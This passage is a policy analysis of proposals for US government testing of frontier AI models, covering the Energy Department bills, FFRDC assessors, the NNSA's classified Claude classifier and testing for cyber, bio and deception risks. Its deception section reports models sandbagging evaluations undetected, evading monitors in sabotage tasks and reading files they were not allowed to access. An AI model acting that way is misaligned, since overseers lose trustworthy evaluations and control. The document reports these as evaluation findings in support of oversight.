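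The bill would apply to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Representative Jacobs's office. They would have to give the department secure access and technical information, and the bill would protect their trade secrets. The department would report to Congress within a year and update the report annually during a seven-year program.

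Maloy's reason for choosing the department is that the laboratories already employ the world's leading experts in nuclear security. Hawley and Blumenthal's reasons, at least as Nextgov and Solender quote them, concern the dangers of AI and the weakness of industry's own checks. Those are reasons to test models, but not to choose the Energy Department over another agency.

### The argument in four premises

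The full case for a program like S. 2938's has four premises:

1. The Energy Department already has valuable staff, data, computers and secure facilities.
2. These assets suit the testing of frontier models.
3. The department can direct them to do the work.
4. Developers should have to submit their models.

It is hard to dispute that the assets exist, but whether they suit the task depends on the test. Weapons designers are well placed to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear bomb, but they have no obvious advantage in predicting a model's effect on labor markets, which S. 2938 would also have the program study. The ATOMIC Act avoids this problem by leaving such subjects out.

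The department's main practical advantage over CAISI is that it can direct the laboratories. It sponsors 16 of them, so the Energy Secretary can make testing part of their regular work, while CAISI has to ask for help. But Congress has limited this power at the NNSA, the weapons laboratories' parent agency. Under the U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*, the agency may spend its AI money, including money for computers, only on its nuclear security missions. Checking a model for bomb-making knowledge would probably qualify, but checking whether it can help design a virus might not.

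The same law, part of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, allows for a national security AI program elsewhere in the department. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, outside users can draw on NNSA resources for such a program if they pay the full cost and do not interfere with nuclear work. A general testing program could therefore still use Los Alamos or Livermore, but it would need a budget, which S. 2938 does not provide.

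### Compulsory testing under either department

The fourth premise has no necessary connection to the Energy Department. If Congress replaced "Secretary of Energy" with "Secretary of Commerce" throughout S. 2938, developers would have the same duties and face the same fines. Congress could also give the Energy Department the lead while keeping participation voluntary. The main proposals already include every combination:

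| Proposal | Lead department | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's current agreements | Commerce | No |
| Cantwell's framework (2026) | Commerce, with NIST setting standards | Yes |
| Department of Energy AI Act (2024) | Energy | No |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Energy | Yes |
| ATOMIC Act (2026) | Energy | Yes, for nuclear risks |

Many supporters of compulsory testing take no position on who should do it. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups urged the Senate to require independent audits of advanced models, but they did not propose an agency in their letter.

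A legal duty would solve a problem with the present system, which lets developers refuse to sign an agreement with CAISI or withdraw from one. It would also give the government a right to the weights, which the voluntary agreements do not appear to provide. The laboratories' physicists and computers are relevant only to who should run the tests once a developer has handed over a model, not to the case for a legal duty.

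### Objections and replies

Critics object most often that compulsory testing would slow American developers. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes Dean Ball, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calling S. 2938 "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill does not give the Secretary an explicit veto, but it might work like one in practice, because it doesn't define participation or limit how long the tests can take, and a hostile Secretary could keep asking for more material. A deadline for the department, like the 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409, would answer much of this objection.

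In the Deseret News article that KSL republished, an aide to Maloy replied differently in defense of the ATOMIC Act, arguing that letting outsiders find out what a model can do is research and does not put guardrails on the model. This argument is less convincing as a defense of S. 2938, which bans the deployment of models whose developers do not cooperate.

Another objection is that a department that does science and builds weapons should not also regulate an industry. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A separate agency took over the regulation of civilian reactors, while research and weapons work eventually passed to the Energy Department. S. 2938 could recreate that conflict, because the Trump administration is pushing the national laboratories to work with frontier developers, as CSIS's *A Security Perspective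 on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes.

Supporters can reply that the department already regulates some industries, for instance by setting efficiency standards for household appliances, and that S. 2938 mainly directs it to gather evidence, leaving Congress free to give permanent regulation to another body. That division of work is reasonable if Congress does eventually decide, but if Congress only kept renewing the program, the department would remain the regulator by default.

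Developers may worry more about their models' weights, since a government store of them would attract spies and S. 2938 has no rules for protecting it. The national laboratories have long experience guarding nuclear secrets, and the Secretary would not have to request the weights for every test. Still, protections like those in the ATOMIC Act would be easy to add.

Some supporters of S. 2938 think it is too weak. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, welcomes the bill but criticizes it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. The Secretary might be able to demand information early, because the bill defines a developer to include anyone who takes steps to start a training run, and the duty to participate does not depend on deployment. But the ban applies only when a model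 leaves the company. This gap is awkward because the coalition complains in its letter of loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, some of which could have happened even if every developer had obeyed the ban.

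## The view that independent research centers should test or assess models

Two proposals from the Federation of American Scientists would involve FFRDCs outside the Energy Department in testing frontier models. Under one, existing defense centers would run the government's classified tests of hacking ability, and the NSA would still decide which models exceed the threshold. Under the other, the Commerce Department would sponsor a new center, the National AI Laboratory, to work alongside CAISI. The proposals conflict over whether existing centers are suited to the work.

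### Liu's proposal for assessors

In a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists on October 9, 2026, Mingyan (Iris) Liu begins by noting that under Executive Order 14409, the NSA both helps set the threshold and applies it. Liu worries that if the NSA wrongly labels a model as covered, the developer will lose time and the government will waste effort. If the NSA misses a dangerous model, the developer may release it without necessary safeguards. Developers also have less reason to volunteer if they cannot see the tests or confirm that their rivals face the same ones.

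Under Liu's plan, the Defense Department would give the testing to FFRDCs that it already sponsors:

1. The agencies that the order names write the classified benchmarks, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department assigns the work to a suitable center, and the developer gives that center access directly.
3. The center tests the model in an isolated computing environment and keeps the full logs and the versions of the code it used.
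4. The center sends its sponsor a classified report on its methods, results and the model's limitations. For each standard, it states whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined".
5. The Director of the NSA uses the report to make the final decision.

Liu names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). According to NCSES, the Pentagon's research and engineering office sponsors the first three, but the NSA sponsors the IDA center. Choosing the IDA center would seem to defeat the purpose, since an NSA contractor would be checking models for the NSA's director.

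As a precedent, Liu cites the SEI's help in designing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification and its assessment standards, which the Defense Department uses to check contractors' security. This is decent evidence that an FFRDC can help turn loose commitments into auditable requirements. But it is mostly evidence about writing standards, a job that Liu would leave to the agencies.

The program would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million in its first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, by Liu's estimate. If the Defense Department could not find the full amount, it could begin with a smaller one-year pilot. Liu also estimates the staff, in years of one employee's work:

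| Work | Staff-years per year |
|---|---|
| Running 15 to 30 evaluations | 20–30 |
| Building secure computing for the tests | 12–18 |
| Writing and delivering reports | 6–10 |
| Total | 38–58 |

Liu calls these figures very general and hypothetical. They look manageable, because the program would need less than one percent of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress lets the department use at its FFRDCs each year. But if all four centers shared the evaluations, each would have only five to eight testers, so the department might do better to choose one or two centers.

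Liu gives two reasons for not using CAISI. Its budget is too small to test enough models quickly, and it is not a national security agency, whereas the order keeps authority with such agencies. The budget reason is weaker than it looks, because Liu's plan also needs new money and CAISI could hire testers with the same $30 million. The second reason concerns who should make the final decision, and CAISI could run tests without making that decision.

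Liu is less clear about timing. The memo presents the centers' work as a replacement for the government's 30-day assessment before release. But under the order, those 30 days apply to models that the NSA has already found to be covered, and the centers' reports are supposed to inform that finding. The centers would therefore have to test a model before the NSA decides. The order sets no time limit for that earlier stage, though developers might want one.

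### The comparison with FedRAMP

Liu bases the division between testing and deciding on FedRAMP, the federal program that checks the security of cloud services for government agencies. The program's founding memorandum called for independent assessments of cloud providers' security, according to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*. As Liu describes the process, an outside assessor examines a service and writes a report, and an agency official then decides whether to accept the risk. Liu would have the FFRDC act as the assessor and the NSA's director make the decision.

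The comparison is slightly out of date. Under the 2026 rules, for services that FedRAMP itself certifies, FedRAMP no longer has assessors write a separate Security Assessment Report or make an overall recommendation. They give their assessment to the cloud provider, which keeps it in its own record. Liu's centers would still report to the government and state a result for each standard. The agency still makes the final decision under FedRAMP, though. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, distinguishes FedRAMP's certification from an agency's own authorization to operate a service.

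More importantly, FedRAMP publishes its rules. A cloud provider can check its own service against them and dispute an assessor's mistakes. A developer could not do this with a classified benchmark, even if an excellent FFRDC ran the test.

The work also differs. A FedRAMP assessor mainly checks whether a company's security practices work as the company describes them, while testers of a frontier model look for the limit of its abilities. More skilled or persistent testers may find a higher limit, so a center's report would need to explain how hard its testers tried. FedRAMP's guidance is a useful starting point because FedRAMP asks assessors to describe what they examined and how, what evidence they relied on, and what remained in dispute.

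FedRAMP also covers many cloud services, which is a good reason to use outside assessors, but there are far fewer frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a different plan, which relies on private assessors. It points out that with roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. This supports Liu's case against building a new private industry of assessors, but it equally supports having CAISI or the NSA test the models directly.

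Even if the division worked well, it would solve only part of the problem that Liu describes. If the NSA and the other agencies choose a benchmark that tests the wrong skills, careful work by the FFRDC will not correct that mistake. The NSA's director could also reject the center's findings, but the center would have produced its own written record, which a cleared congressional committee could ask to see.

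The public would still learn very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has declined to release key documents about its testing framework, despite an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project after a lawsuit. The NSA may already use an FFRDC for some of the tests without outsiders knowing.

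### What an assessor adds without running the model

Liu's centers would run the models themselves, but an "assessor" can also be someone who only reviews other people's tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, calls this kind of review "confirmatory" in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). The reviewer examines how a developer did its assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The Forum distinguishes this from a "robustness" assessment, in which the outsider applies independent methods.

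An FFRDC could review the NSA's tests in the same way. If the NSA found that a model fell below the threshold, a reviewer with the logs might notice that testers gave the model two attempts at each task when they had given an earlier model ten, or that a grader recorded a successful break-in as a failure. The reviewer could also compare the records for several developers to check whether the NSA had applied the same threshold to all of them, which would answer one of the developers' main complaints. The reviewer would not need access to an unreleased model or a large computer.

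The review would be much less useful for finding abilities that the original testers missed. If they never gave the model a common hacking tool, the reviewer could point out the omission but not find out what the model would have done with the tool. The reviewer would also have to trust that the logs were complete. Missing a dangerous ability is probably the worse of Liu's two errors, so a center that never ran the models would be a fairly weak safeguard. The center could instead read all the records and rerun only the doubtful tests, which would cost less than rerunning them all.

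It also matters who chooses the reviewer, because a developer that picks its own can avoid a demanding one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on developers' own evaluations or on vendors that developers select. "Entirely" is too strong, because CAISI also tests models. Under Liu's plan, the Defense Department would choose the reviewer.

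### A new center at the Commerce Department

The National AI Laboratory (NAIL) would do far more than check models against a threshold. Despite its name, it would be a Commerce Department FFRDC and not one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists would give it these tasks:

- develop ways of measuring models that predict how they will perform in real use, and turn them into standards
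- test models for security problems, including jailbreaks, leaks of sensitive data, hidden "backdoors" that trigger bad behavior, and help with biological weapons
- evaluate new models regularly, including foreign ones, and respond quickly to urgent developments
- advise on which models and hardware might need export controls
- help write the guidelines that federal agencies follow when they buy AI

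Only part of this is testing for dangerous abilities. The Federation also argues that better measurement would help American companies export AI and help the United States lead in international standards. Those are the administration's priorities, so the argument makes political sense, but a center with so many tasks might have trouble keeping enough staff free for urgent tests.

The Federation proposes two versions of the center. The smaller, the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge (TACK), would have dozens of researchers and support staff and might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, similar to Commerce's existing cybersecurity FFRDC. It could not do everything on the list, but it could show sooner whether the idea works. The Federation gives no budget for the full version but compares it to the SEI. A center with the SEI's budget would more than double what Commerce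 now spends on FFRDCs.

CAISI would coordinate standards and technical policy within the government and oversee NAIL, which would do the large-scale research and engineering. Keeping CAISI would also help Commerce meet the requirement that the government have enough expertise to judge an FFRDC's work. The Federation recommends that CAISI and NAIL frequently exchange information and perhaps staff. It also cites a panel of experts who thought that the best sponsors decide what research should achieve and let the center decide how.

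This arrangement depends on CAISI being strong enough to supervise a center that could have several hundred employees. The Federation also wants to strengthen CAISI, but Congress might fund only CAISI or the center. The Federation's main reason for not simply expanding CAISI is that federal rules on hiring and pay would still apply. It also considers a nonprofit foundation that would raise private money for NIST, but thinks this could not provide technical work on a large enough scale.

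NAIL could do much of its research on public models, but it would also need access to unreleased ones. It is unclear whether CAISI's agreements, which admit staff from other agencies, would also cover employees of the university or nonprofit that ran NAIL.

### MITRE's recommendations

In a response to a White House request for advice on AI research, MITRE (2025) recommended "Federal Frontier Labs", in which the government would work with developers and universities to adapt commercial models to government missions and train specialized models on federal data. The proposal is mainly for building and using AI.

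Two other recommendations involve testing. One is a network of "assurance labs" for particular sectors, which would check whether AI systems are reliable, resilient and ready for their intended use. The labs would provide secure data and simulations for realistic tests, and could share what they learned. They might tell a hospital regulator whether a diagnostic system works, which is a different question from whether a general model can help someone make a pathogen.

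The other recommendation is closer to standing capacity for frontier testing. MITRE wants the government to fund research that would provide continuous red-teaming of public and commercial American AI infrastructure and operations, as well as testbeds to warn of advances in AI, including in its ability to act autonomously. But the recommendation takes up only a few lines in a passage about foreign adversaries, and it includes no budget or plan for getting access to developers' models.

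MITRE would be a likely contractor for much of this work, though it describes its perspective as free from political or commercial pressures. It already operates one of Liu's four candidates and the Commerce center that the Federation considers too narrow for general model testing. Its experience makes its advice worth hearing, but its support for using FFRDCs is not strong evidence that they are the best choice.

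Commerce has also given MITRE other AI work. In December 2025, NIST announced a $20 million award to set up two centers with the company, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberthreats. The announcement listed technology evaluations among their tasks. By August 2026, according to NIST, the manufacturing center had started a project to increase drone production tenfold in two years, and the other center was to speed up the development of AI agents that detect and fix cyberthreats. Neither project involves general testing of frontier models.

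### Whether existing centers could meet the need

To create NAIL, Commerce would have to verify that existing sources cannot effectively meet its need. The Federation of American Scientists argues that they cannot:

- The SEI knows a great deal about AI systems, but its mission is to develop new capabilities for the Defense Department.
- MITRE's cybersecurity center for NIST works on security, not on evaluating models in general.
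- National laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley aim much of their AI work at scientific discovery.

Liu, by contrast, treats the SEI as ready to test frontier models once it has some extra staff and equipment. The two views are compatible if the SEI is suited to testing models' hacking ability for the Defense Department but not to developing general measurements for Commerce, which seems likely. But the Federation includes security testing among NAIL's tasks, and it is hard to maintain both that the SEI is qualified for that work and that no existing center can do it.

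Whether NAIL meets the legal condition therefore depends on how Commerce defines the need. If the need is to test whether models can hack into computer networks, Liu's four candidates are obvious alternatives. Commerce would have a better case if it wanted one center to develop tests across many subjects, support international standards and advise on export controls, because no existing center does all three.

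The Federation's evidence mostly concerns what the centers do now, but the condition in the *FAR Overhaul* is whether they could effectively meet the need, which might include work they would take on if Commerce paid them. The Federation also notes that many universities and nonprofits have relevant expertise and could operate NAIL. The best argument for using an FFRDC instead of hiring one of them under an ordinary contract is that an ordinary contractor would usually lack an FFRDC's long relationship with its sponsor and its special access to data.

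The condition might not be a large obstacle in practice, because Commerce would do the verification itself and its own Secretary would give the final approval. Congress could also help by authorizing the center in law, as it did for the Department of Homeland Security's FFRDCs in 2002.

Commerce could start testing models without creating a new center. Testing models for hacking ability is close to the existing purpose of MITRE's cybersecurity center, so NIST could probably assign it some of that work under the current agreement. Adding tests for biological risks or deception might change the center's basic purpose, in which case Commerce would have to meet the same legal condition as for NAIL.

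## Whether testing requires cleared staff and classified facilities

Thorough tests of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge require cleared staff and classified facilities. Testers can do most testing for hacking, biology and deception without either, although classified knowledge would improve some of those tests. The most detailed public example of classified testing is the NNSA's work with Anthropic, which began in April 2024, four months before Anthropic signed its agreement with the Commerce Department's AI center.

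### Restricted Data and the missing answer key

Information that meets the legal definition of Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas most other government information becomes classified only when an official decides that it should. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes anything the government has declassified, which includes much of what engineers need to run a power reactor.

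Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine, and the government has applied it to people who never saw a classified document. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, describe how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, used public information to design an atomic bomb on paper in 1976, and the government then classified his design. In 1979 the Energy Department sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, to stop it from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on interviews and public material, but the government argued that the danger came from putting certain concepts together for the first time, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction.

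Zhang and Henderson think a court could treat a chatbot's answer the same way, even if the model learned only from public sources. The precedent is fairly weak, because the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere and no appeals court ruled on it. Still, a developer would be taking a risk by ignoring it.

The rules on Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets, make it hard to grade tests of whether a model's advice on weapon design would work. The grader needs to know the right answer. Someone with a Q clearance, the Energy Department's clearance for the most sensitive Restricted Data, can check the advice against real designs if the job requires it. An uncleared physicist could spot obvious mistakes but could not make that comparison, and any correct answer key the physicist worked out independently would itself be Restricted Data.

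Writing such an answer key in good faith might not be a crime, because the penalties that Zhang and Henderson describe require intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. But Zhang and Henderson also suggest that a developer's public warnings about nuclear risks could help prove it had reason to expect harm, and the Attorney General can seek an injunction before any violation occurs. A developer therefore has no safe legal way to write the key without the government.

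OpenAI's 2024 assessment of its o1 model shows how far a developer can get with unclassified tests. OpenAI used 222 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as enrichment, reactor physics and weapons design, plus 87 that required expert knowledge and extra calculations. It concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help someone develop a nuclear weapon, but warned that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data and could not assess some of the steps. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department. This is good evidence for the department's role, because OpenAI had little to gain from exaggerating the limits of its own tests.

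Some nuclear subjects do not involve secrets. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents a test that the company built with the think tank CSIS to measure how models respond to nuclear policy scenarios. Policy experts can judge those answers without knowledge of how warheads work.

### How the NNSA tested Claude

The NNSA began by red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. By November 2024 the pilot also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic had prepared Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services, a cloud company. It believed the pilot was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment.

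The testing environment matters because a weapons expert can reveal a secret by asking a question or correcting the model's mistake. Testers could not send such messages to the ordinary version of Claude on Anthropic's commercial servers. On a classified system, they can ask whatever they need to and keep a record of any dangerous answers.

However, the engineers who could fix the model may not have the clearance to read the results. The NNSA therefore wrote a list of risk indicators at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic's team. The indicators help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's August 2025 account of the project, its staff then turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

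Anthropic generated artificial conversations from examples that the NNSA supplied, so that it could test the classifier without compromising privacy or exposing either side's confidential information. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran the conversations through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. It credits the national laboratories with helping to develop the classifier, but does not name them or describe what each one did.

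Cleared experts were essential first for deciding what counted as dangerous and later for checking the labels. Uncleared engineers could do the programming in between. A fairly small group of weapons experts could therefore support several developers. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar tools with the NNSA.

The classifier's results measure how well a program recognizes suspicious conversations, not how much Claude knew about nuclear weapons or whether it would give useful help in such conversations. The NNSA examined the model's own answers in its red-teaming, but Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

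### What 96% accuracy means in real traffic

Anthropic reports that the classifier labeled 96.2% of the test prompts correctly, flagging 94.8% of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* notes in a correction that the classifier labeled the remaining 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

These percentages show roughly what share of the test prompts were harmful. If that share is *p*, the classifier's overall error rate is 0.052 × *p*. The reported error rate is 0.038, so *p* is about 0.73. In a test of 300 prompts, about 220 would be harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier would miss about 11 of the harmful ones.

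Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters because real users seldom ask for help with a bomb. Suppose, for illustration, that people have 100,000 conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects and that 100 of them are harmful. The classifier would catch about 95 and miss about five. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag at different false-alarm rates.

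| Assumed false-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 95 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 3.7% | 3,700 | 95 | 2.5% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. A useless program that labeled every conversation harmless would be 99.9% accurate.

Anthropic found false alarms when it applied the classifier to some of Claude's traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second tool, which summarizes flagged conversations in groups, used the added context to identify these as harmless. This seems a reasonable solution, since a false alarm does little harm if another program can dismiss it before anyone blocks the user. But Anthropic gives no error rates for real traffic,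 so it is hard to know how many false alarms the second tool has to dismiss.

The misses are more worrying. Anthropic acknowledges that its artificial prompts were clear examples, whereas someone planning a weapon might disguise the purpose or spread the questions over several conversations. In a more realistic case, Anthropic reports that the classifier caught deliberately suspicious prompts sent to Claude by the company's own red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running. The account does not give the number of prompts or describe any serious effort to hide their purpose.

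### Doubts about the nuclear work

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024), written before the classifier existed, argues that developers' and governments' focus on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has crowded out discussion of what militaries already do with AI, such as surveillance and choosing targets. This is a fair warning against judging the government's whole testing effort by its nuclear work, but it does not give the NNSA a reason to stop testing, since the agency's weapons specialists are not obvious candidates for auditing targeting software.

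Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has also criticized the erosion of established evaluation methods as militaries rush to adopt AI. Part of this criticism applies to the NNSA project. Anthropic published error rates, which is better than only assuring the public that the test worked, but outsiders cannot repeat the test without the prompts, and they cannot learn how hard the NNSA tried to get dangerous answers. If the red-teamers found little, the model may have known little, or they may have asked the wrong questions.

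Zhang and Henderson question whether restricting information is the right approach at all. Morland and Phillips described weapon designs using public sources and no AI, so governments might do better to concentrate on later steps toward a weapon. Phillips drew a similar conclusion in the 1970s and called for stronger safeguards on plutonium. A small group with excellent instructions would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to get. That makes a model's nuclear knowledge less alarming, though a government that already had the material might benefit more from advice. Testing also costs little compared with guarding nuclear material, and governments can do both.

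### Whether the testing continues

It is unclear what the NNSA tests now. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson then said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology, according to Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.

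A "system card" is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has long sections on chemical and biological weapons and on hacking, but none on nuclear weapons. The NNSA may still be testing Claude, since the results could be classified, and Anthropic may still be running the classifier. Readers of the card can't tell whether government experts tested the new models for nuclear risks or, if they did, whether the models passed.

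The episode also weakens the case for relying on the Energy Department to test models. The department has permanent weapons experts and classified computers, but an unrelated contract dispute can put its access to a model in doubt. This would be less of a problem if testing had a legal basis separate from the government's purchases of AI.

### Cybersecurity

The NSA's benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified, but testing a model's hacking ability does not usually require a secret answer key, because staff without a clearance can see whether the model has broken into a test system.

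Developers already learn a great deal this way. Anthropic's September card includes results from several hacking tests, one of them based on the Firefox browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) publicly reports that Astra reached the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

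Cleared testers could still run some tests that others cannot. The NSA knows about flaws and foreign hacking methods that are not public, and it could build copies of military networks that no developer may see. Its staff could check whether a model rediscovers a flaw the government is keeping secret, which would suggest that other people with the same model could find it too. Such tests would help officials decide which systems to protect first. They are much less necessary for discovering that a model is dangerous.

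Cleared staff also need access to the models. The NSA wants access to "all" of them, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Parts of the agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June because of the dispute with the Pentagon, according to a Nextgov/FCW headline. Export controls separately affected other users of Mythos 5 and the related Fable 5. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on July 1 that both models would return once the Commerce Department gave permission.

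### Biology

Biology has no equivalent of the born-secret doctrine, so a virologist who discovers how to make a pathogen more dangerous has not automatically created classified information. Most of the relevant science is in open journals. Developers can therefore hire experts, write the questions and grade the answers themselves.

Anthropic's September card shows how much they can then publish. On a set of virology questions that include images, human experts averaged 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. On two long tasks about obtaining a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. The card names several of the outside organizations that helped build the tests, including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

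Publication also exposes disagreements and weak tests. Anthropic asked experts to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, from 0 (no more than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading specialist). Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. Anthropic also doubts its test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past screening by companies that make DNA to order, because a high score might not mean that the design would work. It plans to stop using the test. If the scores were classified, outside biologists could not see these problems or suggest improvements.

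Some test questions about dangerous pathogens should remain private, but a secure server and a confidentiality agreement are usually enough to protect them. Classified knowledge is more valuable where a model might help repeat the work of a past government weapons program. A cleared biologist may know which step that program's scientists could not complete, and so which advice would be most dangerous. The government could add a small classified test for such cases and keep the rest of the testing unclassified.

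### Deception and loss of control

Testers can judge the results of a deception test without classified information because they create the situation themselves. They know what they told the model to do and can compare its account with a record of its actions. For example, they don't need a Q clearance to recognize that a model is lying when it deletes a file and then denies it.

OpenAI tested Astra's conduct in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But when testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI later revised the card to emphasize that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. Anthropic reports that one of its outside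 testers saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a test environment to read files it was not supposed to access.

For these tests, outside testers mainly need extensive access to the model (including its written reasoning where possible), experienced researchers, and isolated computers that the model cannot easily escape from. A classified facility could provide that isolation, but so could a well-run unclassified one. Requiring clearances would exclude some of the best researchers in a small field, including many foreign nationals.

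Deception could also undermine the nuclear tests. If a model can deliberately underperform, weapons experts might get a falsely reassuring result even with perfect answer keys. They would need help from people who study deception, who may not have the clearance to take part. Testers could address this by checking the model for deliberate underperformance on unclassified physics questions before moving it to the classified system.

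### What secrecy costs

The main drawback of classified testing is that outsiders cannot find its mistakes. They do not know what the NNSA learned about Claude, so they cannot compare Claude with a newer model or a competitor's. Even industry's unclassified work on the subject is hard for outsiders to examine. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* will release material about the creation of nuclear threats only after careful expert review. This is sensible for anything that might help someone build a bomb, but the people who could criticize the work may see little of it.

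In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for eleven months on about 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The outlet argued that this was more serious than the finding about misaligned AI that most of the press had covered. Readers could debate that claim because Anthropic had published the facts. If a classified nuclear safeguard failed for as long, the public might never hear of it.

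Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that secrecy has spread beyond nuclear weapons to the White House's testing framework, and that lawmakers criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy in August. The White House also wants a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tests them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). If that review delays the British tests, the developers could lose a second opinion from experienced government testers before release, when it would be most useful.

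The Federation of American Scientists objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs based on faith in institutions rather than verifiable evidence. In tests of AI models for nuclear risks, the public will have to take some of the evidence on trust, but not all of it. Without revealing how to build a weapon, the NNSA could publish which model it tested, when, for how many hours, with which safeguards removed, and whether the developer fixed the problems the agency found.

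A second cleared team could check the classified part of the testing. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore already review each other's work on the nuclear stockpile, and they could do the same for AI tests. Both belong to the NNSA, so they would not be fully independent. But they would be more likely than an uncleared auditor to notice that a model's answer was dangerously close to a real weapon design.

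## Whether testing needs the laboratories' supercomputers

Testing a finished model takes only a small part of a national laboratory's supercomputer, and the developer's computers can often run the tests. Large machines become more useful when testers retrain a model to find the limit of its abilities. Secure machines matter most when the test questions are secret or the government holds the model's weights.

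The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* makes the case for the laboratories' computers. Seven national laboratories have AI testbeds, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes (the linked computers that make up a supercomputer). Staff use them to red-team models, and the department describes them as a neutral platform that can hold sensitive data. Some can hold classified data. These advantages come from security and ownership, so they would be just as valuable on a fairly small machine.

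### The machines and who gets to use them

The usual unit for the largest machines is the exaflop, a quintillion (10^18) calculations a second.

| Machine | National laboratory | Speed in exaflops | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | 1.809 | Classified nuclear weapons work |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 1.353 | Unclassified science |
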